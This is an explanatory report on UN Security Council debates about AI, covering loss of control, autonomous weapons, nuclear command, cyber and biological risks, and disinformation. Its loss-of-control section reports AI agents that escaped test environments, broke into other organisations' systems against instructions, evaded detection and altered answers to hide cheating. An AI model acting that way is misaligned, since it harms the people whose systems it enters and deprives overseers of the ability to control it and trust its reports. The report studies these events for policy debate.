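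Supporters of a Council role mostly argued that it should contribute on matters within its own mandate. France gave conflict prevention and peacekeeping as examples. Uzbekistan, which had supported four General Assembly resolutions on AI, said the Council should complement them by focusing on peace and security. Canada went further, arguing that the Council's authority made it "uniquely positioned" to apply the principles of the UN Charter to the digital world and to affirm that international law covers AI. A short resolution or presidential statement would be enough for that.

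Nobody put one forward. The meeting closed on 26 September without a text, like the two formal meetings before it.

| Date | Convener | Format | Briefers | Main question | Text adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Briefing | António Guterres, Jack Clark, Yi Zeng | What opportunities and risks does AI bring for peace and security? | None |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Briefing | António Guterres, Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li | How does AI affect conflict, and how should governments manage it? | None |
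| 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea | Open debate | António Guterres, Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi | How can the Council help ensure the responsible use of AI? | None |

South Korea and Slovenia, the elected members that had done most to keep the Council discussing AI, both left at the end of 2025. Latvia, which joined in January 2026, had promised during the debate to press AI as "an urgent issue of peace and security". Four of the five countries that join in January 2027 also spoke. Austria said the Council had a duty to deal with AI and should use it to improve early warning and mediation. Portugal wanted the practical guides, Trinidad and Tobago asked the Council to work with the General Assembly, and Kyrgyzstan, which was still campaigning for its seat, called for international standards. None of the four asked the Council to adopt binding rules of its own.

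## Why did loss of control reach the Council in 2026?

Loss of control was a side issue at the Council's earlier meetings on AI. Britain's 2023 note had one sentence on it, and South Korea's 2025 note had no question about it. At the South Korean debate, according to the United Nations summary, Yoshua Bengio warned that "if we don't learn how to build trustworthy AI", people would be in danger from those who misuse the systems and from systems that depart from society's norms and laws. On 23 September 2026 France devoted a whole meeting to loss of control. Bengio spoke again, and this time much of what he described had already happened.

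In the months before loss of control reached the Council, AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers against instructions. An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task with little or no supervision, for example by writing and running code.

### The incidents behind the meeting

In the best-documented incident, OpenAI was evaluating some of its agents internally in July 2026 when they escaped their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose website developers use to share AI models. Hugging Face's own timeline, as reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026), lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, an average of about one every 25 seconds.

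In September, as the General Assembly opened its new session, the UN's new scientific panel on AI published a brief on the July incident. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described a swarm of OpenAI's agents that had coordinated with one another without permission. Diplomats who distrusted an American company's account of its own failure now had an account from a UN body.

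OpenAI has also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of software, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

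On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, who was also in New York, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government portal for health statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

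The Australian breach was in one way more awkward for diplomats than the July incident. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American, so other governments could treat the July incident as a matter for the United States. In the Australian case, an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's system, and that government did not know for about three months. Whether such an incident could count as a threat to the peace is a separate legal question.

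In these cases, AI systems acted against their operators' instructions, which is only half of what loss of control means. The other half is that nobody can reliably stop or correct them, whereas the July incident ended after five days and left a trail that investigators could follow. A sceptic could fairly call it a containment failure at one company, which better engineering might have prevented. But Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the agents had also tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide their cheating. More secure test environments would not solve that problem, and a system that conceals what it is doing is harder to correct.

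Governments were paying more attention to AI. The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, notes that speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. Days before the session, Guterres had named runaway AI as one of three "existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality.

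### Two meetings in September

The Council had already discussed AI once that month, in a closed informal interactive dialogue on 2 September about practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*. The dialogue was only for exchanging views.

The choice of topic is easy to understand, because states can discuss better early warning without accepting any limits. The Center on International Cooperation expects the permanent members to resist rules on the military AI they are developing. It thinks that using AI to improve the Council's own work on prevention and peacekeeping is "potentially less contested".

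Three weeks later France, which held the presidency, took on the harder subject. Foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired a ministerial-level briefing titled "Artificial Intelligence and International Security", the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The guests were Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. No earlier meeting had heard from more than one AI company. These three were the company whose agents had escaped, the company those agents had attacked and a competitor that had reported incidents of its own.

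France also had to explain why the subject was the Council's business, which Russia and Brazil had questioned in 2023. It argued that AI makes it easier to obtain dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. That would bring the subject within the Council's remit, since it already deals with the spread of biological and chemical weapons.

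The argument is sound for misuse, and it explains why the Council might care about a terrorist with a capable chatbot, but it has little bearing on an agent that nobody directed to do harm. France may have preferred it because it builds on decades of Council work, whereas the Council has no comparable history with accidents at technology companies. France therefore justified a meeting about loss of control largely on other grounds.

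Barrot spoke more broadly. He compared the state of AI to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and to the beginning of the atomic age, according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026). As with the atom, he said, countries must regulate AI to gain its benefits and "avoid the worst". A Chinese-language report by the news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), adds that he wanted the development of AI's abilities to keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged governments to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global mechanism for governing AI.

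France still wanted the UN to set the standards, as it had in 2023, but its main worry was no longer disinformation. The comparison with nuclear technology also suggests a limited role for the Council. States regulated that technology mostly through treaties and a separate agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the Council became involved mainly when particular countries seemed to be breaking the rules.

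### What the four guests asked for

Bengio wanted governments to agree that no company or country may develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and, later, safe to deploy. He also proposed licences for frontier AI, like those for medicines, aircraft and nuclear energy, and compulsory liability insurance. Insurance would matter even if nothing went wrong, because an insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has good reason to charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them.

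The first test is the difficult one, because a developer would have to show that a model is safe to train before the model exists. Bengio told the same meeting that the companies have "no convincing technical solutions" to the risks. If he is right, an honest examiner would have to turn down the most capable systems for now. Strict licensing could therefore amount to a pause, although Bengio did not call for one.

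Altman proposed a similar principle, that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Aligning a system means making its aims and behaviour match what people intend. Altman also asked for common international standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of new weaknesses. The biggest difference from Bengio's plan is that Altman stated his principle as a duty of the companies, while Bengio wanted independent experts to judge the evidence and governments to issue the licence.

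But Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and had to go through democratic governments, as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He reminded the Council that rival countries had cooperated before when they faced a powerful new technology.

Amodei's proposals took more account of the Council's divisions. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Next, governments would need ways to assess what frontier models can do and to verify that others are keeping their promises, as Bengio had argued in 2025. Amodei also wanted common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying governments of incidents that matter for global security.

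A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would be the easiest of these to agree on, because nearly all states have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. So it would also add the least to existing law, unless it included verification. It would not address loss of control, the subject of the meeting.

Delangue could describe an attack by an autonomous agent from the victim's side. He drew a different lesson from it than the other two executives. He thought the main danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that attackers may have better systems than defenders, and a few companies or countries may have better systems than everyone else. He said companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely to themselves. He suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent did, so that others can learn from an incident.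 He also called for wider use of open-source AI tools, which anyone can obtain and adapt.

All four wanted better reporting of incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism, and Altman wanted fast, accurate reports that classify incidents consistently. The Australian breach is a stronger argument for this than any of the speeches. A duty to notify would have placed little burden on OpenAI and would have let Australia start investigating months earlier. It would also require much less trust than inspections, because a government can receive a warning without opening its own laboratories to anyone.

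They all opposed concentrated power too, but their remedies for it conflict. Licences, safety cases and insurance are expensive, so they could leave the field to the few companies that can afford them. Open-source tools spread power more widely, but once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, no regulator can reliably recall it. Bengio wanted more people to take part in decisions, through a "real global dialogue" on how companies develop the technology for the public good. Delangue wanted more people to have the technology itself. His company's business is sharing AI models, so he had an interest in that remedy, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in standards they could help write.

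Much of this was outside the Council's normal work. National governments issue licences and require insurance, and specialised bodies write technical standards. Bengio told the Council that it faced a threat none of its members "can contain alone". That is a reason for international cooperation, but he did not say how much of it should go through the Council.

### Is the race a choice?

According to Bengio's speech, the companies say they continue because they are locked in a race to make AI more powerful, and that they would slow down if they could. Their reasoning is that a company that stops alone loses customers, investors and staff to its competitors, one of which then builds the dangerous system anyway, perhaps less carefully.

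The companies had said they would slow down if they could. Bengio told the Council not to accept this. He said that "the race is not a law of nature", because it results from the companies' own choices, and that everyone loses it. His reply to the companies was "They can", but he added that nobody should count on them to slow down.

Both accounts can be true. Each company chooses to continue, but it expects the others to continue too. A common rule can solve this kind of problem, because no company loses its place if all of them have to slow down. The companies' account is therefore a weak excuse for what any one of them does, but a fairly good argument for regulating all of them. Their account is also hard to reconcile with Altman's own principle. If a company should not build a system without strong evidence that it is safe, a competitor's progress is no reason to go ahead without that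 evidence.

Bengio's account, which attributes the race to choices the companies made, also leaves out competition between governments. The day before the meeting, President Trump said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology as it tried to beat China. Even if Altman and Amodei agreed to slow down, their government might not want them to, and companies elsewhere would not be part of the deal. This may be why Bengio wanted international agreements, and why he appealed to the Council's members as countries that the race threatens equally.

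### The suspicion of marketing

Many people doubt that the companies mean their warnings. A chief executive who says his product could endanger humanity is also advertising its power, and strict rules can benefit companies that are already large. Bengio said he understood the distrust, but the behaviour of the agents was "well documented" and many independent experts had validated it.

That is a good reply about the incidents, because the count of 17,600 actions comes from Hugging Face, the company under attack, and the Australian government had no reason to advertise OpenAI. The scientific panel's brief is slightly weaker support for Bengio because he co-chairs the panel.

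Delangue accepted the facts but objected to the story others built on them. He warned against fear-based narratives, and said that science-fiction imagery and descriptions of AI as if it were human could frighten the public and should not drive decisions. Barrot used such imagery when he referred to HAL 9000. Bengio came close to describing AI as if it were human when he said that the agents' actions "would be crimes if committed by a human". The comparison conveys how serious the actions were, but a crime usually requires intent, and the incidents do not establish whether an AI agent has any.

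The reply also does not cover the companies' forecasts. Amodei told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly, and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". No investigation of a five-day incident can confirm such claims. Bengio conceded that the future "remains uncertain and debated" but argued, much as he had in 2025, that the harm could be so severe that governments should act anyway. The incidents strengthen his argument by showing that some of the behaviour he feared is real, but they provide little basis for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

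### Britain's answer

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the AI companies were telling governments "in stark terms" that preventing disaster could not be left to the companies. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said. He said governments had to ensure that AI is safe and that AI companies are transparent, and had to get better at guarding against accidents. In his view, countries would obtain AI's enormous benefits only once regulation was in place.

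This was a much firmer position than Britain took in 2023, when it treated the risk to humanity as a future problem. Miliband now wanted a single set of global standards for safe development. But he planned to pursue them in the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027 and where he said AI would be central to discussions.

The G20 includes most of the countries with large AI industries, and it can discuss a subject without first establishing that it threatens international peace. But it works by consensus and includes all five permanent members of the Council, so a government that would veto a Council resolution can also hold up a G20 text. None of the Council's ten elected members in 2026 has a national seat in the G20, although the European Union and the African Union represent some of them. Bengio had told the Council that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", and the G20's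 limited membership means it is not the obvious place to do that.

The other three permanent members were further apart. The United States rejected new global governance structures, China called for solidarity and cooperation, and Russia wanted each state to decide on its own controls. With the permanent members divided, the week's most concrete progress on reporting AI incidents took place outside the Council, in what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal between the United States and China. Daniel Forti, who follows the UN for the think tank International Crisis Group, told the Associated Press that the UN was "not in the driver's seat" on AI but was still involved.

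### The elected members' turn

The presidency then passed to two elected members, Greece in October and Latvia in November. Both chose to hold meetings on new technology, with themes closer to the Council's ordinary work than France's had been. Greece held an open debate on emerging technologies and maritime security on 29 October. In *Statement at UN SC High-Level Open Debate*, Pavļuta-Deslandes (2026) thanked Greece on Latvia's behalf for raising "a topic of growing importance".

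Latvia chose new technologies and Ukraine as the two priorities for its first Council presidency, as its Foreign Ministry announced in *Latvia to hold the presidency of the UN Security Council* (2026). The choice of new technologies kept a promise Latvia had made during the South Korean debate. On 24 November President Edgars Rinkēvičs chaired an open debate on "Conflict resolution in an era of rapid technological change". The theme covered drones and disinformation as well as AI, and the premise was that new technologies now spread around the world within months rather than decades.

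Guterres brought loss of control back into the discussion. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked governments to agree on "common baselines for frontier AI systems", common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. A common baseline is presumably a minimum standard for the most capable models, wherever a company builds them. He also wanted governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight.

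Much of this was close to what the guests had requested in September. Like Bengio, Guterres compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account, and he wanted the same for AI companies. He also warned of an "uncontrolled race", which he blamed on both commercial interests and rivalry between countries, a fuller explanation than Bengio's. He connected the race with conflict in a more familiar way too, saying that AI's demand for critical minerals, energy and water was already raising tensions within and between countries. Most of his other warnings concerned AI on the battlefield and AI-generated falsehoods.

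Guterres's request for baselines and verification for frontier models was more specific than his 2025 call for consistent rules. He wanted governments to use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and did not ask the Council to write the baselines. He said the Council had a "special duty" to ensure that competition over new technologies does not destabilise international peace and security, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility. Those countries include the United States and China, both permanent members of the Council.

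The day before, at a separate Special Summit on AI Safety, Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight and said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to develop the framework within a year. Governments had just missed his deadline for a treaty on autonomous weapons. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the new deadline.

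The most practical development of the autumn, which received much less attention, was the first meeting of the Council's informal expert group on technology, peace and security on 18 November, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports. The group resembles the working group on AI that Yi Zeng proposed to the Council in 2023, although it covers technology in general. It could also help give the Council structured access to technical expertise on AI, which the Center on International Cooperation found it lacks. A formal subsidiary body would need more agreement among the permanent members than currently exists, but an informal group can start with less. Latvia, which stays on the Council for another year, can press for the group to take up frontier AI.

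## What have members said about AI in war and its misuse?

Except at France's meeting on loss of control, governments at the Council's meetings on AI have talked mostly about armed forces that use the technology and people who misuse it. Many of their differences emerged at South Korea's debate in September 2025, where 76 countries spoke. Guterres discussed most of the same subjects again at Latvia's debate on 24 November 2026.

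### Must a person decide on every use of lethal force?

In September 2025 nearly every government that discussed weapons wanted people to stay in control of them, and some gave moral reasons. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said on 24 September that soldiers who commit terrible acts sometimes feel guilty later, and that some have apologised to the people they harmed. She said algorithms and armed drones have no conscience, so "we cannot appeal to their mercy". The Holy See argued the next day that machines cannot make moral judgements and must never replace human judgement in matters of life and death. On this view, it is wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

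Other reasons were practical. Switzerland said on 25 September that AI-based decisions can be too fast for people to control. Costa Rica feared that faster decisions would lead to miscalculation and unintended escalation.

Governments differed over what human control would require. Algeria wanted a human to take every decision to use lethal force, while Panama asked for human oversight "at all critical stages", according to the United Nations transcript of 24 September. According to the transcript of 25 September, Germany wanted people to take the final decision, Romania wanted them to have authority over a lethal weapon at all times, and the five Nordic countries called meaningful human control a "general principle", which seems to leave room for exceptions. At the November 2026 debate, India called for human oversight, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human Oversight in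 AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026). Oversight is probably the weakest of these demands, since a person can oversee a system without approving each thing it does.

Suppose a military base has a few seconds to shoot down an incoming missile. Nobody has time to approve each shot, but an officer can decide when to switch the defence system on, which area it covers and what it may fire at. In another case, software gives an officer a list of buildings to bomb, and he approves each one after glancing at it for a few seconds. Only the bombing has a human decision behind every strike, but it is probably much more dangerous to civilians. A rule based only on whether a human made the decision would not account for this difference in danger.

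Speakers also differed on which uses of force should require human control. Guterres asked in September 2025 for human control and judgement in every use of force, which would cover the missile defence system. Algeria and Romania spoke of lethal force, which would not normally include shooting down an unmanned drone. China opposed lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention, and France opposed leaving life-and-death decisions to weapons that operate without any human control. Read literally, the Chinese and French positions rule out very little, because a person nearly always launches a weapon or switches it on.

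Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, thought armies had already given up much of this control. He said on 25 September that in current wars "human fingers even today are often not on the triggers", because armed forces must identify and deal with so many targets so quickly. He did not name a war or a weapon. If he is right, a requirement for human control would force some armies to change what they do now.

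### A new treaty, or the law that exists?

The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and to take precautions before they attack. On 25 September 2025, Mexico reminded the Council of Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It wanted states to do this review before building AI into any weapon. Estonia said that the laws of war apply fully to new technologies. Switzerland said that existing law already applies to AI and that every country can act under it.

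An army that uses a weapon unable to tell civilians from soldiers is probably already breaking the laws of war. A treaty would add most if governments object to machines selecting people to kill even when the selection is lawful, as the Holy See does. Guterres has moved towards that view, at least in his wording. In July 2023 he proposed banning weapons that lack human control and cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war. In September 2025 he mentioned only the lack of human control.

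Portugal endorsed his proposal on 24 September 2025. The next day Costa Rica asked for clear rules and prohibitions as soon as possible, and Ecuador wanted a binding framework for military AI in general. The Holy See wanted an immediate moratorium on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, as well as a treaty. Bulgaria preferred to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Armenia argued that governments should not discuss the benefits of military AI until they had agreed on how to regulate it.

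Other governments put more weight on voluntary measures. Japan wanted "realistic and practical efforts" towards responsible use and a common understanding of what AI can and cannot do. In his speech on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said AI would help soldiers and political leaders make better and faster decisions, and that American national-security systems would meet the privacy, civil liberties and transparency standards in American law. He did not mention a treaty or international law.

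Some countries feared that their enemies would ignore any limits. Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said on 24 September that "malign actors" were racing ahead and that his side also had to invest in AI for defence, with human oversight. Lithuania called AI a cornerstone of deterrence the next day, and Bulgaria wanted to preserve a technological edge. None of the three opposed rules, but a country that expects its neighbour to cheat would have little reason to join a treaty that nobody can verify.

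Ukraine both relies on military AI and wants limits on it. On 25 September its foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, read out President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's call for global rules on AI in weapons, which Zelenskyy considered as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Sybiha said such rules would be harder to enforce than those on weapons of mass destruction, because those weapons are difficult to develop, acquire and transfer, while AI "has no physical borders".

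France supported a future international instrument but said in September 2025 that the government experts working on it in Geneva must continue beyond 2026, in effect accepting that they would miss Guterres's deadline. The experts did miss it, and on 21 November 2026 they received another two years. Three days later Guterres told the Council that "killer robots must have no place in our future", Global Issues reports, and again asked governments to start negotiating urgently.

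### Does AI belong in nuclear command?

In September 2025 Guterres said that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He repeated this on 24 November 2026 and called the potential integration of AI with nuclear command, control and communications "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua.

The newer warning covers much more than the launch order. A government could promise that only its president will order a launch and still use AI in the systems that detect attacks. If the software mistakes a flock of birds for missiles, the president might order a launch because of a false alarm. On 25 September 2025, Mexico argued that AI in nuclear command could shorten the time for decisions and so increase the risk of miscalculation. Indonesia called the integration of AI into these systems a "real and looming threat".

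Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, argued that human judgement and conscience had so far restrained nuclear war, and that AI has no conscience and nobody can hold it accountable. Balakrishnan similarly said that deterrence rests on each side assuming that the other is human, has inhibitions and instinctively values life. If governments handed these decisions to AI, their opponents could no longer assume this.

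Better AI early-warning software might expose a false alarm that a tired officer would believe, but nuclear attacks are so rare that engineers have no real examples to test the software on.

Costa Rica wanted governments to address AI under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, starting with its next review conference. Guatemala wanted significant human control over nuclear weapons and the systems that deliver them. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, said on 24 September that countries should communicate about AI and nuclear weapons to reduce the risk of miscalculation.

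None of the five permanent members, all of which have nuclear weapons, mentioned nuclear command in their speeches that day. This does not show that they want to automate launches, since a short speech leaves out many things. But Costa Rica, Indonesia and Mexico have no nuclear weapons, and a rule would only work if countries that have them accepted it.

### Who answers for a wrong target?

Armies can use AI to suggest targets without giving it control of a weapon. Liechtenstein said on 24 September 2025 that armies increasingly use AI to automate targeting, and that biased algorithms can produce unacceptable results "without even the hypothetical prospect of accountability". Mexico gave the example of biased facial recognition, which could misidentify people as targets.

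It can be hard to assign responsibility for a mistaken airstrike when several people contributed to it. For example, a company might train the software on poor data, an analyst might pass on its suggestion, an officer might approve it and a pilot might drop the bomb. Each can say that they relied on someone else or on the machine. Switzerland warned that it may be unclear who is responsible, and that people's judgement may suffer if they do not notice a bias in the system.

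Pirc Musar reminded the Council that a human being wrote the code behind every automated decision. That does little to settle who is responsible for an attack, because the programmer may know nothing about the attack in which an army uses the code. Estonia said responsibility for using force must stay with states and individuals, never with machines. The Nordic countries wanted it to be possible to hold companies liable as well.

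States are easier to hold responsible than individuals because they answer for what their armed forces do, whatever equipment they use. To convict an individual of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to prove intent or knowledge, and an officer may honestly have believed the software's output. If courts accept that excuse too readily, commanders will have a reason not to check their software closely. Guterres warned of this on 24 November 2026, when he said that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability". He also worried that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring, which makes it harder to say who should answer for its use.

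In September 2025, the Maldives suggested that armed forces use "battlefield black boxes", presumably similar to flight recorders, which would help investigators reconstruct what the system recommended and what the operator did. Germany said that users must be able to assess the data that goes into a model. Both ideas would help only if armies let outsiders see the results, and many would refuse on grounds of secrecy.

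### What members alleged about current wars

Pirc Musar said that Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine had become testing grounds for military technology. Other speakers made more specific accusations, often against an enemy.

| War | Speaker and date | Allegation about AI | Support offered in the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Ukraine, 25 September 2025 | Russia uses AI to kill and to spread propaganda, and is "probably" already sharing its battlefield experience with North Korea or Iran | No particular strike or transfer |
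| Gaza | Maldives, 25 September 2025 | Israel uses algorithms to commit "genocide at machine speed" | No particular system or attack |
| India and Pakistan | Pakistan, 24 September 2025 | For the first time, one nuclear-armed state used autonomous loitering munitions against another | No details of how autonomous the weapons were |
| Yemen | Yemen, 24 September 2025 | The Houthis use AI for false propaganda, and access to the technology led to attacks on shipping | The attacks on shipping, but not what AI contributed to them |

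A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, and then crashes into the target. Some need an operator to choose the target and others do not, so Pakistan's allegation depends heavily on the word "autonomous". India replied the next day by accusing a neighbour of sponsoring terrorism and did not discuss the weapons.

The Maldives alleged that Israel was committing genocide and that AI was speeding it up. Israel denies committing genocide. Egypt cited the destruction in Gaza as a reason for UN rules on military AI, but did not say how much of it AI had caused. On Yemen, the UN press summary, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*, is more cautious than the speech, and says only that the Houthis used "certain technology" against ships.

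Germany said Russia attacked Kyiv with at least 600 drones in August 2025, killing 25 civilians. It did not claim that AI had guided the drones, and it said analysts expected the full effect of AI on the battlefield to come later.

Governments' statements about their own side are better evidence that armies are using AI, although governments had good reason to make that use sound good. Ukraine said it used AI in air defence and had started testing it for clearing mines. Lithuania described a Ukrainian system called Sky Fortress, which uses AI and acoustic sensors to identify incoming threats and match them with affordable ways of shooting them down. It said the system had saved thousands of lives but did not explain how that figure was calculated. Lithuania also said that Ukraine used AI to improve targeting and to tell enemy fighters from civilians, a task that Mexico thought biased software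 might get wrong.

In September 2026, Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology at the University of Michigan, told Borenstein and Peltz that a Russian drone seemingly using AI had made a targeting decision the month before that killed three Ukrainians. Toyama was not speaking for a government, and his claim is hard to verify because investigators cannot easily tell from wreckage whether an operator or a program chose the target. Zelenskyy was more tentative that week, telling the General Assembly there was a "real possibility" that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield.

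### Cyber attacks

Governments gave fairly consistent accounts of how AI could lead to a security crisis. France said on 24 September 2025 that AI makes people who exploit weaknesses in computer systems more capable. Guterres said that AI-enabled attacks could disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure in minutes, and Guyana pointed out that armed groups and criminals could carry them out as well as states. If a power grid fails and nobody knows who did it, a government might blame the wrong country and retaliate, the kind of misunderstanding Balakrishnan feared.

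The evidence was strongest for the early steps. Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said his country had recorded over 100,000 confirmed incidents in 2024, which he blamed mainly on Russia. The figure doesn't show how many of them involved AI. Estonia recalled a large state-backed attack it suffered almost twenty years earlier. That attack came long before today's AI models, which shows that a society can be vulnerable without them. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence of what AI agents can do to a computer network, although nobody had told the agents to attack it.

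Nawrocki also called AI a "shield" against these attacks, and Kenya said the technology could detect and neutralise threats in real time. This complicates any attempt to restrict it, because defenders would lose the same tools as attackers. Members also disagreed about where to deal with the problem. Algeria suggested building on the UN convention against cybercrime, while Russia wanted AI-enabled attacks discussed in a new UN forum on cyber security where all countries take part equally. Liechtenstein was more interested in punishment, and had prepared a report on how the International Criminal Court's founding treaty applies to cyber warfare because it thought the law was still unsettled.

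### Chemical and biological weapons

One concern is that AI gives expert knowledge to people who could not otherwise get it. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said on 24 September 2025 that everyone, including terrorists, now carried "superhuman expertise" on their phones. He warned of new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that malign actors could easily get. Latvia mentioned weaknesses in biosecurity the next day. In November 2026 Guterres said that military AI could amplify risks in the life sciences.

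Bengio had warned the Council of the same danger in 2025. None of these speakers cited an attack in which AI had helped, but that is a weak reason to dismiss the risk, since governments want to prevent the first such attack. Besides having instructions, an attacker must obtain materials, handle them safely, produce enough of the weapon and spread it effectively. AI could help with several of these steps by answering questions when an experiment fails, but the speakers did not explain how much difference this would make.

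If knowledge is the main obstacle, governments need to control what AI models will explain and to whom. If the main obstacle is materials and equipment, governments could do more by checking who buys them, which many countries already have laws for. AI could also partly offset the danger by helping to monitor the spread of weapons of mass destruction, a benefit that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, mentioned.

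### Terrorist recruitment and planning

On 24 September 2025, Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha Vásquez, gave the clearest account of how terrorists benefit from AI. He said extremist groups use it to radicalise, recruit and raise money, exploiting social media and video games to find vulnerable people and then spreading hateful propaganda automatically. Such groups have always looked for lonely or angry recruits, but software lets a few people approach many more of them. He did not name a group or a case.

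Guyana was more worried about weapons, saying that autonomous weapons are cheap, accessible and easy to produce, so armed groups can use them for violence. China thought that the Council should pay attention to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks, and should promote a joint response. This is one of the few dangers of AI that China asked the Council to address. Egypt and the Philippines said that AI could also help governments trace terrorists or assess threats.

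The Council returned to the subject on 11 September 2026, at a counter-terrorism briefing 25 years after the attacks on New York and Washington. Global Issues reported that speakers would probably focus on militants' growing use of AI, drones and encrypted platforms to recruit people and plan attacks, and that members would adopt a statement. Governments need to distinguish between these three technologies, because encryption hides messages from the police whether or not anyone used AI to write them, and a person can fly a cheap drone without AI.

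### Disinformation

For the Council, the most direct danger from AI-generated falsehoods is to its peacekeepers. Morocco said on 24 September 2025 that disinformation and hate speech threaten missions' work and the safety of their soldiers. For example, a fake video of peacekeepers arming rebels could draw an angry crowd to their base before anyone can deny it.

Falsehoods can also ruin peace talks. Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that "parties that cannot agree on what is real cannot agree on peace". Bangladesh said in September 2025 that in a country as crowded as its own, false stories spread very quickly online and have serious consequences offline, especially when they come from abroad.

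Romania gave some of the best evidence of misuse. It said on 25 September that it had seen AI-generated content and AI-supported social media campaigns in a hostile foreign state's attempts to interfere in its democratic processes, and that institutions in Moldova were reporting the same risks there. Romania did not name the state or say how many votes the campaigns had changed, though a campaign's effect is much harder to establish than its existence.

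Russia, which Ukraine accused of using AI to spread propaganda, had given a similar warning the day before. Its representative said that AI-generated news and fake content could influence public opinion and elections.

Members are much less likely to agree on how to respond to disinformation, because someone has to decide what is false. Bangladesh wanted technology companies to cooperate more with governments, and Liechtenstein wanted rules that hold the people who develop or use AI tools responsible for violations. Austria emphasised free expression, independent media and teaching people to judge what they read. Kratsios argued that heavy regulation makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He has a point about governments that call any criticism disinformation, but his argument does not help a peacekeeping mission that needs to stop a dangerous rumour the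 same day.

### AI for early warning, mediation and peacekeeping

At the meeting the United States held in December 2024, Guterres said AI was already helping to identify food shortages, predict where people would flee, and find and clear landmines, according to the United Nations record. He hoped it could soon detect patterns of unrest before violence broke out. Predicting violence is harder than predicting hunger, because people change their plans when they learn that someone is watching.

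In September 2025 governments suggested many more uses. Slovenia listed ordinary tasks such as translation, summarising field reports and planning routes. Singapore thought software could identify likely trouble spots and choose where peacekeepers should patrol. Britain mentioned sentiment analysis, in which software judges people's mood from what they say or write. France supported early-warning systems in Africa and Unite Aware, a UN platform that helps missions make decisions.

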